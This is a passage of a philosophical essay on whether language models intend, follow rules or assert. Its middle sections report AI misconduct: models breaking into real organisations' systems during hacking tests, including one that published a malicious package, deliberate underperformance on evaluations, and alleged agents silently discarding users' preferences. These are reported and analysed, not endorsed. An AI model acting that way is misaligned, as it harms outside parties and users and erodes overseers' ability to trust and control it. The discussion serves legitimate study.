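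In 2024, Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann made a related argument with the example of *algospeak*, the coded language people use to avoid automatic moderation online. Someone may write "unalive" instead of "kill" to keep a platform from hiding the post or closing their account. A model can use the word just as fluently, but it has no account to lose and no audience it wants to reach. Birhane and McGann conclude that current models cannot use language the way people do.

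These accounts describe a real difference between models and living things, but it is less clear that purposeful speech requires a body that could die. Someone who consoles a bereaved friend may have the friendship at stake, but not their own survival. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this by saying that norms can also arise from a network of habits that a person maintains by acting on it. One of them gives the example of being a philosopher who struggles to write that very passage correctly. This describes human purposes much better, but it weakens the connection to biology, because a network of habits doesn't obviously need a living body. An AI agent that keeps notes on its projects and acts on them for months would have something a little like such a network. The comparison is still weak, because if an engineer deletes the notes, the agent will usually carry on as if they had never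 existed.

### Whether words without intentions mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that because models lack intentions, the sentences they produce have no meaning. This is a more drastic conclusion than Gubelmann's, which is that a model does nothing with its sentences.

The argument starts with ambiguous words. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to have said something true. But most people who hear the whole story judge that she said something false. What "bat" meant therefore depended on her intention, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

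Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves, and infinitely many sets of conventions could govern them, so something about the speaker has to connect a word to one set. If Sita says there is something in the boot, whether she means a car's trunk or a shoe depends on which variety of English she intends to speak. But she can't mean just anything she likes. In Toronto, she could hardly expect her listeners to think of a car when she says "boot".

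Sita doesn't have to think about conventions while she talks. An *implicit* intention is enough, and she has one if the thought she is expressing explains why she said the words. She has two concepts for the word "bat", and the one in her belief led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even an implicit intention of this kind. A model's tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning, and "bat" receives the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. Training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which. If it has any implicit intention, they say, it is to predict the next token.

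They explain the appearance of meaning by comparing a model with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence. A reader will automatically interpret the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, but will agree on reflection that it means nothing. They call the meaning readers supply through this pretence *ersatz meaning*. It can still be useful. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, they do well to take the word as referring to the animal.

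Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book has meaning, because the copier preserves what the author meant. A condolence card should have meaning for the same reason, since somebody wrote the sentence and the printer reproduced it. But on this view, the chatbot's identical sentence would mean nothing. This is odd, because the chatbot's sentence, unlike the card's, would have been different if the father had retired rather than died.

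Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against models rests on a point about computing that is only half right. "Bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, but by the later layers its list in a sentence about caves differs from its list in a sentence about cricket, and the difference affects which words come next. This is quite close to Sita's situation, in which two internal states for one word lead her to say different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that neither of the model's states is about animals, because the model has only processed text.

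Whether that matters depends on how words come to refer to things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that a student who has read only a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to talk about him. She inherits the reference from earlier users of the name, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Steffen Koch makes an argument similar to Mandelkern and Linzen's, holding that names in model outputs refer to whatever they standardly refer to in the language they came from. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls his strategy needlessly controversial.

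Hattiangadi and Schoubye also offer a thought experiment meant to show that meaning has no influence on what a model produces. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights. But the patterns in a text depend on what its words mean, since people write about bats and caves together because bats live in caves. Holding the patterns fixed removes the route by which meaning could affect training. In the same way, a smoke alarm would seem not to respond to fires if we compared only cases with the same amount of smoke, because fires set it off through smoke.

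### Error, deceit and recklessness in recent models

The malfunction test is meant to show whether a distinction makes sense, and researchers now try to draw that distinction in practice. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives when it isn't under pressure to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. Comparing this belief with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing it with what the model states under pressure measures honesty. A model that is wrong about the Great Wall of China in every setting is mistaken, but one that answers correctly when asked plainly and falsely when a false statement would serve its instructions counts as lying.

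An investigator could examine the deer case in the same way. If the model told a wildlife photographer exactly where to find deer at dawn, it could hardly have misled the hunter out of ignorance. The word "hunt" might have caused the bad advice, so the investigator would also ask about hunting ducks and about photographing deer for a hunting magazine. If the model gave bad advice whenever doing so would save a deer, and only then, the goal of protecting deer would predict its behaviour better than any fault would.

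*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious. It defines dishonesty as stating what the system assesses to be false, and notes that researchers can sometimes discover a system's assessments by examining its internal workings. When they can't, it treats honesty as undefined for practical purposes. On that view, the test gives no answer for some models, but that doesn't show that those models only malfunction.

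Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested in 2025 whether models underperform on purpose, and found that some sometimes do. A deliberately low score is a good case for the malfunction test because achieving it can require a working ability. Someone who guesses at a hundred questions with four options each will get about 25 right. The chance of getting five or fewer is less than one in a million, so a candidate who did would almost certainly know many of the answers and be avoiding them. Models rarely make it so obvious, but the example shows that inability and deliberate underperformance can produce different results, which an observer could check.

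#### The Mythos 5 incidents

A harder case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. The models were taking tests of hacking ability, in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public collection from which most Python programmers install software, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

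In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Part of the evidence was that fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its commands one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, its written reasoning clearly recognised such signs at about 1% of its steps. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but seldom did while pursuing the task.

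The researchers also returned to points just before the harmful steps, changed what the model had in front of it, and ran it again.

| Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Hints that the target was real, just before it settled on its plan | It wrote that the target might be real far more often (about 88% of runs, up from 11%) but went ahead about as often |
| One line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
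| A reminder to stay within the task, immediately before the next step | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |

Mythos 5 often stopped when it received information about what was real or allowed. In this it was unlike a faulty thermometer, which will keep reading five degrees too high even if someone explains that a child's treatment depends on it. But it was also unlike a person, who wouldn't usually forget within three steps that they had no permission to attack a stranger. The hints changed the model's written reasoning but hardly changed its actions, which is a problem for the view that the reasoning explains the actions.

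Gubelmann's test covers only malfunction and deliberate wrongdoing, so it leaves out recklessness. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend has a working car and isn't trying to hit anyone, but she is still acting, because she is trying to get home and ignoring a danger she could see. Gubelmann might classify recklessness as a malfunction, as he suggests one could with Yacob's thoughtlessness, but thoughtless people fail to notice the harm. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a separate incident from the same summer, investigated by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model often acknowledged that continuing could cause harm but continued anyway.

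Barandiaran and Almendros, who take the enactive view, hold that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, and they take this as a sign that it has no norms of its own. Anthropic describes another model, an internal research model, that first concluded it was in a replica of the whole internet, later worked out that its target was real, and then stopped its attack without anyone telling it to. It had detected its own error, though stopping may have been luck, since it usually carried on when researchers reran it from nearby points.

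The same assessment also supports Gubelmann on one point, because Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise it was given. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, which matters because recklessness in the full human sense requires beliefs about the risk.

#### A dispute over a dating service

In November 2026 people began asking Gubelmann's question about Claude in earnest. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), developers complained that Claude was sabotaging their work, which Anthropic denied. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, published records that he says show Claude's helper agents labelling skin tone a "protected trait" and discarding members' preferences about it, after a manager asked to keep every preference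 that didn't reduce accuracy. One member who asked for light skin and blue eyes had both preferences discarded. The same rule discarded preferences about freckles, because the system didn't track freckles.

If the records are accurate, the agents appear to have dropped the skin-tone preference deliberately, since they wrote down a reason, and to have lost the blue eyes through an ordinary bug. The evidence is weak, because Kozloski is a party to the dispute and began by asking a rival company's model to check for sabotage. Still, nobody involved seems to have found the distinction between a deliberate change and a bug senseless, and Gubelmann's joke about an assistant that mistranslates on purpose may now describe a real possibility. His other requirement is harder to meet, because a tendency to treat skin tone as a protected trait most likely came from Claude's training, which would make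 it the kind of imposed rule he excludes.

### Whether people set their own purposes

Gubelmann can therefore accept that models sometimes go wrong purposefully and still deny that the purposes are their own. Training made Mythos 5 persistent, and a prompt specified what it should find. Without that training and prompt, it would have had no reason to attack anyone.

But people's purposes also have outside causes. Nobody decides to feel hunger or to want company, and natural selection explains why we do. The friend who writes "I'm so sorry" may do it partly because her parents once made her write to a widowed neighbour. If a goal belonged to someone only when nothing outside them had produced it, nobody would have goals of their own, including the goal of consoling a friend.

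Gubelmann's account doesn't require that much. He defines an intrinsic goal as one that a being couldn't stop pursuing without ceasing to be the kind of being it is. A cell's striving to survive qualifies, regardless of how evolution produced it. The friend's wish to console does not qualify so easily, because she would stay alive if she stopped caring about other people's losses. A hunger striker is an even harder case, because refusing food is clearly purposeful but works directly against staying alive.

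Gubelmann explains how the hunger striker differs from the cell by appealing to what he calls *moral autonomy*, the ability to consider whether a goal is sensible or permissible. Suppose the friend grew up in a family that never mentioned the dead. As an adult she decides that the rule was cruel, and she asks the bereaved person about his father. The goal is hers because she has thought about it and could have rejected it, even though other people taught her to think about such things.

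This is a much more convincing account of what makes a purpose someone's own, but it makes the contrast with organisms less decisive, because thinking about whether a goal is a good one doesn't obviously require a metabolism. Kant thought that intelligence about means, reflection on ends and self-maintenance belonged together. Gubelmann believes that models already have the first without the other two, and he admits that this makes it harder for a Kantian to insist that reflection on ends always requires a living body. He finds the prospect of such reflection without a living body unsettling, because a mind that didn't depend on any particular body would support the dualism that Kant rejected.

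Suppose a model refuses a task, gives a reason and keeps refusing when the user argues. Gubelmann would attribute the refusal to a rule that engineers trained into the model. But the friend's conscience also came from a kind of training, so Gubelmann needs to explain why her upbringing became part of her while the model's training remained an outside imposition. He could say that she can revise what she was taught, but then it matters how far models can do the same, and their lack of a living body doesn't settle that.

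Gubelmann could also answer that things matter to her. She can be lonely or ashamed, and she will die one day, while the model has nothing comparable to lose. That may well be true of present models. But the undertaker could follow the norms of condolence without caring about the particular death, so Gubelmann would have to show that no consideration could count as a reason for a being that cared about nothing, and the examples of the bacterium and the watch don't show this.

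## The view that a speaker must be bound by rules, not just match them

Followers of Wilfrid Sellars ask more about which rules bind a speaker than about what the speaker wants. The most influential of them, Robert Brandom, defends *inferentialism*, the view that a sentence gets its meaning from what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. For example, "The funeral is on Thursday" rules out the funeral being on Friday, and someone who saw no conflict between the two wouldn't understand the sentence. Sellars called the practice of justifying what one says the *space of reasons*. Several writers argue that language models are outside it, because their outputs match the rules of language but the rules don't bind the models.

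It is surprisingly hard to say what it means for a speaker to be bound by a rule, even when the speaker is a person. Saul Kripke set out the difficulty in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, using the simple example of addition.

### Addition and quus

Suppose Ines has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes the "bizarre" sceptic who then asks what makes her so sure that she used to mean addition by "+". Perhaps she meant *quus*, a function that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines like this:

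x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If she did mean quus, the answer 5 agrees with her past use of "+", and she has changed its meaning without noticing.

Nobody believes this about Ines. The puzzle is to find the fact about her that makes it false. Her past answers can't be that fact, because even if she had worked out all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 (counting 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 separately), her answers would fit quus as well as addition. She also never gave herself an instruction about 68 + 57, because she had never thought about it. If she says that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, the sceptic can reply that she has counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant something that gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles.

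A more promising reply is that she had a *disposition* to answer 125. Before anyone asked, it was already true that she would say 125 if they did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups the objections to this reply under finitude, systematic errors and the normative character of meaning. According to the finitude objection, some numbers are so long that Ines would die before she finished reading them. She therefore has no disposition to give their sum, although "+" surely has a correct answer for them.

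Systematic errors cause more trouble. Suppose that her brother Tomas always forgets to carry from the units column to the tens.

| Sum | Addition | Quus | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 34 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 28 + 36 | 64 | 64 | 54 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 115 |

We want to say that Tomas is adding and doing it badly. But if he meant whatever function his answers fit, he would never make a mistake, because every answer he gave would be correct for that function. He is disposed to give wrong answers as well as right ones, and nothing in those dispositions marks 115 as wrong. One could say that he means the function he would compute under ideal conditions, but then one has to specify those conditions. Defining them as the conditions in which he gives the sum assumes that he means addition, which is what the definition was supposed to help prove.

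The remaining objection matters most for language models. Tomas's dispositions determine only what he will say, but if he means addition, there is an answer he ought to give. A complete list of the answers he would give to every question still wouldn't show that some of them are errors.

#### When a machine breaks down

Kripke also considers whether a machine could settle what someone means by "+". Ines might build a calculator and declare that by "+" she means the function it computes. If a wire melts and the display shows 5 for 68 + 57, we would call that a breakdown. But the laws of physics hold for the melted wire just as they did for the intact one, and if a different designer had wanted the wire to melt at that moment, the calculator would be working as intended. Kripke concludes that a machine breaks down only relative to the program its designer intended. Ines therefore can't use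 the calculator to explain what she meant, because whether it is working depends on her meaning.

A language model fits this account awkwardly. Engineers can calculate the probability it assigns to every possible next word after any prompt, so they can know its dispositions far better than anyone knows a person's. Suppose a model correctly adds numbers of up to twenty digits but makes mistakes with longer ones. Even a complete record of its probabilities wouldn't show whether it adds badly or computes some other function well. With a calculator, we could settle this by asking what its designer intended, but nobody designed the particular calculation the model performs. Its developers did want good answers, so the wrong sums are still errors by their standard.

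Something else would have to make these outputs errors by the model's own standard. Some philosophers think that a history of selection makes it an error for a frog to snap at a bee, and training might do the same for a model's outputs. The sceptic can question this too, because a history of selection contains finitely many cases and so is consistent with selection for more than one function.

### Rules as instructions and rules as habits

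Writing the rule down may not solve the problem, because a written rule can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. When his teacher asks him to go on past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil says that he went on in the same way. He took "add two" to mean what we would mean by "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, and so on".

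The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can take that explanation in an unexpected way too. If people always needed an interpretation to apply a rule, they would need another to apply that interpretation, and nobody would ever write the next number. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases.

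Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, applies this regress to computers. The title alludes to Wittgenstein's remark that God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. A programmer can put a rule into software, and some internal state of the machine can represent it, but a representation of a rule can itself be applied rightly or wrongly. If this is right, finding the words "console the bereaved" in a model's reasoning trace, or a pattern inside the network that represents them, would not be enough to show that the model follows that rule.

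A computer can stop the regress because each instruction causes the next step without needing to be interpreted. But that leaves only causes, and the melted wire also caused the next step, so causing a step isn't enough to make it the correct one.

Brandom thinks philosophers have repeatedly made one of these two mistakes. He calls them *regulism*, the view that following a rule means consulting an explicit instruction, and *regularism*, the view that it means behaving in a regular way. Regulism leads to Wittgenstein's regress. Regularism fails for much the same reason as the appeal to dispositions, since any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. Whatever Tomas does next will continue one of them, so on this view nobody could make a mistake.

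Brandom argues instead that norms exist in practice before anyone states them. People treat what others do as correct or incorrect, and they can do this without a rule in mind. A family that winces when a guest changes the subject too soon after a death has a norm about when to do so, although nobody in the family could say exactly how long a guest should wait.

### Keeping score of a claim

Brandom describes conversation as a game in which participants keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements.

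Suppose that on Monday Leila, a friend of the bereaved man, tells his cousin and his brother, "The funeral is on Thursday." She has committed herself to that claim and to what follows from it, for example that the funeral is this week and that mourners have to arrive by Thursday. She also can't contradict the claim unless she takes it back, so she can't tell a caller that he has until Friday to order flowers for the service.

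Whether Leila is entitled to the claim is a separate question. She is entitled to it if she has good grounds, such as a call from the undertaker that morning. If the cousin asks how she knows, she owes him an answer. Her entitlement can also pass to other people. If the cousin repeats the date to an aunt and the aunt asks how he knows, he can refer her to Leila.

Only the brother knows that the undertaker rang him later to move the funeral to Friday, and that the ferry crews are going on strike on Thursday.

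| | The cousin's score | The brother's score |
|---|---|---|
| Is Leila committed to "The funeral is on Thursday"? | Yes | Yes |
| Is she entitled to it? | Yes, because the undertaker told her | No, because the undertaker has changed the date |
| Is she committed to "The funeral is on the day of the ferry strike"? | He hasn't heard of the strike, so he has no entry for this | Yes, though she doesn't know it |
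| Does the scorekeeper accept her claim? | Yes | No |

The entry about the strike shows how Brandom's account differs from regularism. Leila has no disposition to say that the funeral is on the day of the strike, since she hasn't heard about the strike. But her claim commits her to more than she has in mind, so the brother can still say, "Then nobody will get here from the island," and she has to respond.

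Nobody's score is final, either. When the brother mentions his call, Leila may withdraw her claim, or she may answer that she spoke to the undertaker again after he did. If she withdraws it, she no longer has to defend the date, but the cousin and the aunt lose the grounds she gave them, and she probably ought to tell them.

### The case against models

An assistant program with access to the family's email could also tell the cousin, "The funeral is on Thursday." If he asked how it knew, it could cite the undertaker's message. If the brother corrected it, it would probably apologise and give the new date. This raises the question of what the program lacks that a human speaker has.

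Some months before the release of ChatGPT, Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguished conforming to a norm from participating in one. His example is someone who tells a friend, "There is a tiger." The speaker is now committed to the animal being a mammal and a living thing, and to having good grounds for thinking so. If it turns out to be a large tabby cat, the speaker has to take back the claim that it is a tiger, but not that it is a mammal. A captioning program might output the same sentence whenever a picture has the right visual features. Schlangen calls this *norm conformance*. *Norm participation* also involves treating the norm as a reason, which people can offer, ask for and challenge.

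They can challenge it by saying that the norm doesn't apply here, because the animal has spots and is therefore a leopard, or by asking why anyone should accept the norm at all. Schlangen mentions an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables for tax purposes. Tomatoes are fruit in biology but vegetables in everyday usage, and the court chose everyday usage. Records of how people use the word would hardly have been enough to settle whether everyday usage should have authority over biology.

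Schlangen thinks such negotiation is a normal part of talking. He cites a study of infants in their first months of speech, in which about half of their attempts led to *repair*, meaning clearing up or correcting what someone said. Another study, of several languages, found attempts at repair about once every 1.4 minutes. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need repair, but replies that there is no single set of correct norms for it to be accurate about, and that what counts as a "weed", for example, depends a good deal on who is gardening.

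Schlangen's case was easy to make against the systems of 2022. When he held up two objects in front of his screen and asked GPT-3 which was green, it repeated its earlier remarks about green being refreshing and vibrant. Today's chatbots can look at pictures, ask what a user meant, defend a choice of word and concede when the user has a better argument. If participation consisted only of making these moves, it would be hard to deny that models participate.

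#### Calibration instead of initiation

More recent critics accept that models behave like speakers who follow rules, but deny that this is enough to count as following them. The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" takes this position, and Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends it in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. He grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, and that their outputs are often indistinguishable from a competent speaker's. But he argues that this shows only that they conform to a pattern. Inferring from this that a model follows rules would mean accepting regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way.

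Sambrotta compares models with children. When an adult tells a child that an animal is a leopard, the adult treats the child as having made a claim and as answerable for it. This initiates the child into the practice of making claims. A model, Sambrotta argues, learns which words tend to follow which, and later fine-tuning adjusts those tendencies without changing the kind of thing it has learned. It may master norms of a sort, but these concern which tokens occur together, not what follows from what. He describes the result as calibration and thinks more of it would only produce a better simulation.

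Sambrotta proposes calling the outputs *degenerate speech acts*. A wedding guest who says "I now pronounce you married" doesn't marry the couple, because a guest lacks the standing to do so. Sambrotta thinks a chatbot's statements fail in a similar way. They have the form of assertions, but there is nobody there who could take on the commitment an assertion involves. He rejects the idea that the chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, and suggests that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat its outputs as assertions.

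#### Used within norms

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues Jia and Tohmé distinguish instead between taking part in a practice and being a tool in it. A judge's gavel has a role in a trial, and there are right and wrong times to bang it, but the gavel doesn't take part in the trial. They argue that people use language models in this way within norm-governed practices.

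They are replying to Gubelmann's *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024). Gubelmann, who denies that models can act, takes a more favourable view there of their grasp of meaning, arguing that the norms of a language leave patterns in what people write and that a model can infer the norms from these patterns. Kripke's sceptic would point out that any finite body of text fits many different norms, but the same is true of everything a child hears.

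Floridi and colleagues take Gubelmann's argument to rest on feedback from human graders, although his main text emphasises patterns in the training data. They reply that such feedback only superficially resembles giving reasons, because a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason, can't consider whether to accept it, and bears no responsibility for the rewarded output.

They also present their view as a diagram. One path runs from a person's situation through written sources to a set of propositions, and another runs through a prompt and a model's output to a set of propositions. In the last step of the second path, the user interprets the output as saying something about the world. This fairly describes how someone learns a fact from a chatbot. But the cousin has to interpret Leila's words too, and we could draw the same arrow from her sentence to what he takes it to say. The diagram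 illustrates the view that only the user supplies meaning, but gives no independent reason to believe it.

Floridi and colleagues also say that commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states, but Brandom explains having a belief as largely a matter of having a certain kind of commitment. An inferentialist therefore can't simply argue that models have no commitments because they have no beliefs.

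#### Rules on the reader's side

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives the most detailed account of where the rules are if the model isn't following any. He argues that talking to a language model is a new kind of *language game*, Wittgenstein's term for an activity in which words have their use. In this game, he says, only the human enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output has no standing until someone takes it up.

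On this account, a model supplies candidate moves, and the reader forms the rules as the conversation goes on. Suppose the bereaved man asks a chatbot for help with a eulogy. He finds the first draft too grand and the second too jolly, and by the third he has worked out that he wants to leave out anything his father would have laughed at. The drafts helped him find this rule, which he didn't have when he started, but Fenoglio would say that only he follows it.

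Fenoglio's example is programming by conversation. An experienced developer gets sound code from a model, while a novice using the same model gets code that looks right but fails on inspection. Fenoglio attributes the difference to what the person knows. The example also creates a problem for him, because the novice's code is faulty even if the novice never notices. The reader's own judgement therefore can't be what makes the code right or wrong. Fenoglio can answer that the standards come from the practice of programming, which the novice has only begun to learn. But then the community supplies the rules, and the reader has them only as one of its members. A reader without that community would face the sceptic's question just as Ines does.

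Fenoglio argues that no improvement in models could change his conclusion. On his account, someone who makes a commitment takes up a position among people who can challenge them, sanction them and stop taking their word, and no behaviour could show that a system occupies such a position. In experiments, groups of interacting models have settled on shared conventions, but he considers these stable patterns that become norms only if people at some stage treat them as norms. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position among people, and denies only that a model could gain it by its own efforts.

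### What a community adds

Fenoglio relies on Kripke for the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines what would count as continuing correctly. But Kripke's argument was about people. If it shows that an isolated model follows no rules, it shows the same about an isolated person. So it isn't enough for critics to say that a model has only dispositions and statistical regularities, because the sceptic can say this about anyone. The critics need to show that a community gives people something it doesn't give models.

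Kripke's own suggestion, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is known as the *sceptical solution*. On this view, no fact about Ines makes it true that she meant addition, but people are still justified in saying that she did when her answers agree with theirs often enough. Saying so is useful because a customer who believes that a grocer can add will trust him with the bill. On Kripke's account, the community accepts a person as someone who can add once she passes enough of its tests, and as a normal speaker once she passes enough tests of other kinds.

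Kripke's view is hard to use against language models, because the models agree with us about sums, about what follows from a funeral's being on Thursday, and about nearly everything else we would use to test a speaker. A pocket calculator also agrees with us about sums, but it fails every other test, so our refusal to count it as a member of the community doesn't give us a reason to exclude the models. If membership depends on passing the tests, a modern model has a better claim to it than many people who are learning the language.

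Appealing to the community's agreement also has limits. A community has only ever worked out finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether we have all meant quus, or some other function that differs from addition at numbers nobody has reached. And if being right just meant agreeing with the others, a whole community could never be wrong.

Brandom avoids the second problem because he doesn't give the community a verdict. In his account there are only particular people keeping score from their own points of view, and each of them can distinguish what others take to be right from what is right. He doesn't try to answer the first problem by finding some more basic fact underneath. What makes the brother's score of Leila correct or incorrect is a further question about norms, and Brandom accepts that it is norms all the way down. (Hannah Ginsborg has proposed something more basic, namely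 that a learner can take her own response to be fitting before she grasps any rule.)

If Brandom is right, belonging to a community lets Ines and its other members tell one another that they are wrong, and it changes what she may go on to say. It doesn't give her a hidden fact that fixes what she means. Critics of language models tend to overlook a consequence of this view. If facts about behaviour and its causes can't add up to a commitment, then facts about how a model calculates its next word can't by themselves show that it has none. The critics have to look at how people treat models and how models respond to that treatment.

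### Whether correction in training could be enough

Engineers and graders do tell models that they are wrong, on a large scale. Sambrotta discounts this, arguing that the norms guiding a model's training remain statistical. That describes pretraining well, since the standard there is whether the network predicted the next token, but it doesn't fit much post-training. A grader who marks down an answer because its conclusion contradicts its premises is applying a norm of inference, and so is a program that checks whether each line of a proof follows from the lines before it. The mark then changes the model through arithmetic on its weights. But an adult's correction also physically changes a child's brain, and nobody concludes from this that the child failed to learn the norm the adult was applying.

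Floridi and colleagues' reason is that a model can't consider whether to accept a reward. This has a similar weakness, since a one-year-old can't consider whether to accept her mother's correction either. Adults treat her as a speaker before she is one, and this is part of how she becomes one.

Sambrotta's 2023 paper gives a different reason. To hold a system responsible, people must be able to sanction it, and Sambrotta argues that a sanction works only on something that can appreciate it as a punishment or a reward. He thinks machines can't, because they neither suffer nor enjoy anything. If this is the real obstacle, machines fall short because they lack feeling, and the view depends less on rules and reasons than it seemed to.

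An example from Brandom suggests a way to state the objection without mentioning feeling. He imagines a community that lets people into a certain hut only if they carry a leaf from a particular tree. The community might beat anyone who enters without a leaf, or it might treat the offender as having lost the right to attend the weekly festival. A beating can work just by making people less likely to repeat the offence, whereas losing the right changes what the offender may properly do next, and everyone else has to keep track of that change.

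Correction in post-training resembles the beating, whether or not it hurts, in that it makes certain outputs less likely. The grader doesn't conclude that the model has forfeited the right to say something, and the model has no way to object that the grader misread the question. Leila, by contrast, could tell the brother that his information was out of date.

Users come closer to imposing the second kind of sanction. An editor who catches a chatbot inventing a quotation may refuse to accept quotations from it afterwards. She would also stop trusting a bathroom scale that was five kilos out, so her refusal alone doesn't show that she regards the chatbot as a speaker. But the chatbot, unlike the scale, may give her a reason to change her mind by producing the page on which the next quotation appears.

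A more serious obstacle is that it isn't clear what would carry the score. Training changes the weights, but people make and withdraw claims in conversations, and a popular model takes part in a vast number of conversations at once with the same weights. Suppose the cousin and the aunt both ask it when the funeral is, and because of the random draws one is told Thursday and the other Friday. If Leila had said both, she would have contradicted herself and would have to withdraw one of the claims. In the model's case, it is hard to say who has contradicted themselves. We could treat each conversation as having a separate speaker, but then most of these speakers stop existing within the hour, and nobody can hold them to anything the next day. More correction in post-training might lead the model to give the right date in both conversations, but it wouldn't make either speaker answerable for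 what the other had said.

Even within a single conversation, models may be bad at keeping track of their commitments. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, treated one answer from a model in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series as a set of commitments. He pressed the model to restate its position in morally loaded terms, then told it to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything it had said. One answer from one model can't support a general conclusion. Still, this is the right sort of thing to test, because a scorekeeper relies heavily on what a speaker does after giving up a claim. It would also matter to inferentialists such as Marchettoni (2025), who in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* would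 admit to that space any AI system that can play the game of giving and asking for reasons.

The difficulty about what carries the score is partly an engineering problem. Suppose the family's assistant kept a record of what it had told each relative. When the brother corrected the date, it could work out that the cousin and the aunt had relied on the old one, and write to both of them. People could then hold it on Friday to what it had said on Monday. Fenoglio would reply that the family, not the assistant, had made those messages count as a correction. But the family also had to treat Leila as someone whose word counts, and they did so partly because she goes back and puts things right.

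## The view that models already take part in norm-governed language

The argument that a sanction works only on something that can suffer or enjoy it implies that speaking depends on feeling. Ryan Simonelli questions this dependence in "Sapience without sentience: an inferentialist approach to LLMs" (*Asian Journal of Philosophy*, April 2026). The terms *sapience* and *sentience* come from Brandom. As Sambrotta explains them, sentience is the conscious awareness that an animal uses to find its way around according to its needs. Thermostats and land mines respond reliably to things without being sentient. Sapience is the ability to understand concepts, which for an inferentialist means being able to tell what follows from a claim and what it rules out. Simonelli proposes that sapience may not require sentience, though many philosophers assume it does. If he is right, a language model could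 grasp concepts without feeling anything.

Inferentialists can accept this more easily than most philosophers of language can. A woman born unable to feel pain can learn that burns cause it, that nobody in severe pain is comfortable, and that a sudden pain in the chest is a reason to call an ambulance. She could become a good anaesthetist, and it would be strange to say she lacked the concept of pain. She does feel other things, so her case shows only that someone can grasp a concept without having the feeling it is about. But inferentialists who think sapience requires some feeling have to explain what the feeling contributes, because their test for understanding involves only claims and reasons.

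By this standard, a model that produces true sentences about pain would also have to draw the right consequences from them, notice when two of its claims conflict, give grounds when asked, and be committed to what it had said. Sambrotta concentrates on commitment, arguing that even if sapience and sentience involve different kinds of norm, nothing could have sapience without being accountable, and that models aren't accountable. This is a better argument than the one about suffering, because it would apply even to a machine that had feelings.

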